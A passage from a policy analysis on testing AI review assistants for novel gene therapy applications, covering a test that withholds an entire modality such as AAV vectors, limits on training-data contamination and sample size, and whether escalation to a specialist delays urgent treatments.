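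After these tests, the paper proposes trials under realistic conditions. One is a shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases but nobody uses its output for care. An agency could likewise run an assistant on current gene therapy applications and compare its flags with the concerns reviewers raise on their own. The paper also describes trained actors who play patients. The equivalent in drug review would be a fictional application with a planted problem, such as a table of doses higher than any given before.

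Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not set a level of scrutiny for each level of risk. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper does not explain how developers should derive the requirements behind their pass marks. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That exchange is less attractive for an assistant that reviews gene therapies, because correcting the assistant after monitoring reveals an error would not reverse treatments already given.

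### A test that withholds a whole modality

None of these methods shows how a tool will handle a kind of product that did not exist when its developers built it. A test can imitate that situation by removing an existing modality from development. Suppose an agency chooses AAV vectors:

1. An independent team removes every item about AAV vectors from the data that developers use to train detectors, write instructions, select examples and set thresholds. It also removes them from the document collection.
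2. The developers finish the system and can no longer change it.
3. The team mixes AAV items with new items on familiar products, at a realistic rate such as 20 in 1,000.
4. Reviewers work through them with the assistant. They know that it is a test but not which modality is missing.
5. The team records the detection rate, the false alarm rate, the number of cases that reached the specialist and the time this took.
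6. The team repeats the test with other modalities, such as antisense drugs, and reports each result separately.

The agency should plan for the worst of these results, since nobody knows which modality the next one will resemble.

The test is uncontaminated for a small classifier, because developers control all of its training data, but not for a language model trained on thousands of papers about AAV vectors. Drapeau points out that users of such models cannot prove that a test case was absent from the training data. The team can withhold AAV vectors from everything the agency adds, but not from the model's original training, so the result may look better than it would for a truly new modality. Fictional products reduce this problem if their details contradict what the model would predict from known products. Applications filed after the model's training cutoff would also help.

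The small number of test items is another limit. Even if the system catches all 50 AAV items, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. If the 50 items come from only three products, they are not 50 independent cases, and counting each product as one case raises the upper bound to 63%.

A new modality may also be easier to notice than a new product within a known one. Kelorin has a familiar shell, so a detector that recognised AAV vectors as a group could still miss it. The team should therefore also withhold a single route of administration or everything above a certain dose. A test set becomes less useful once developers see the results, because they will adjust their system to them. WSGR reports that the FDA is asking whether independent bodies could hold test data under restricted access, which would slow this down. Even a perfect score would show only that the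 right cases reach the specialist, because the test does not measure how well the specialist decides.

### Would escalation delay urgent treatments?

Adding a specialist to the review of every novel gene therapy will delay treatments for which patients have no alternative, and a dying child may not be able to wait another month. Developers may also abandon a product if they cannot predict how long the extra step will take.

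The delay depends mainly on when the specialist gets involved and how long the queue is. A sponsor can usually begin a trial 30 days after filing an IND unless the FDA objects. The triggers for Kelorin depend only on answers on a form, so the specialist can start on the first day, while other reviewers read the rest of the application. Finding a problem with the dose on day 3 leaves almost four weeks to fix it, whereas finding it on day 28 may force the agency to stop the trial from starting.

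The objection is right if the agency adds flags without adding people. In the example above, one specialist needs more than 32 days to clear the queue at the lower threshold, which is longer than the review period. With the triggers and the stricter threshold, the queue takes about two and a half weeks. The specialist should work through it in order of urgency, not date. If nobody has dealt with a case by its deadline, it should go to the deputy at once and not count as cleared, since that would treat a lack of staff as evidence of safety.

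A specialist can still approve a therapy after escalation. One who has doubts about Kelorin, for example, can let the first patient receive it under close observation and decide about the second a few weeks later. For a patient who will not live that long, the specialist, the doctors and the family may reasonably accept a risk that nobody can estimate. KJ Muldoon was the first patient to receive his therapy, and he received it within months of his birth because experts worked on his case from the start. The only unavoidable delay is the interval between the first few patients. For a disease that progresses over years, that interval is short compared with the time an AAV vector stays in the body.
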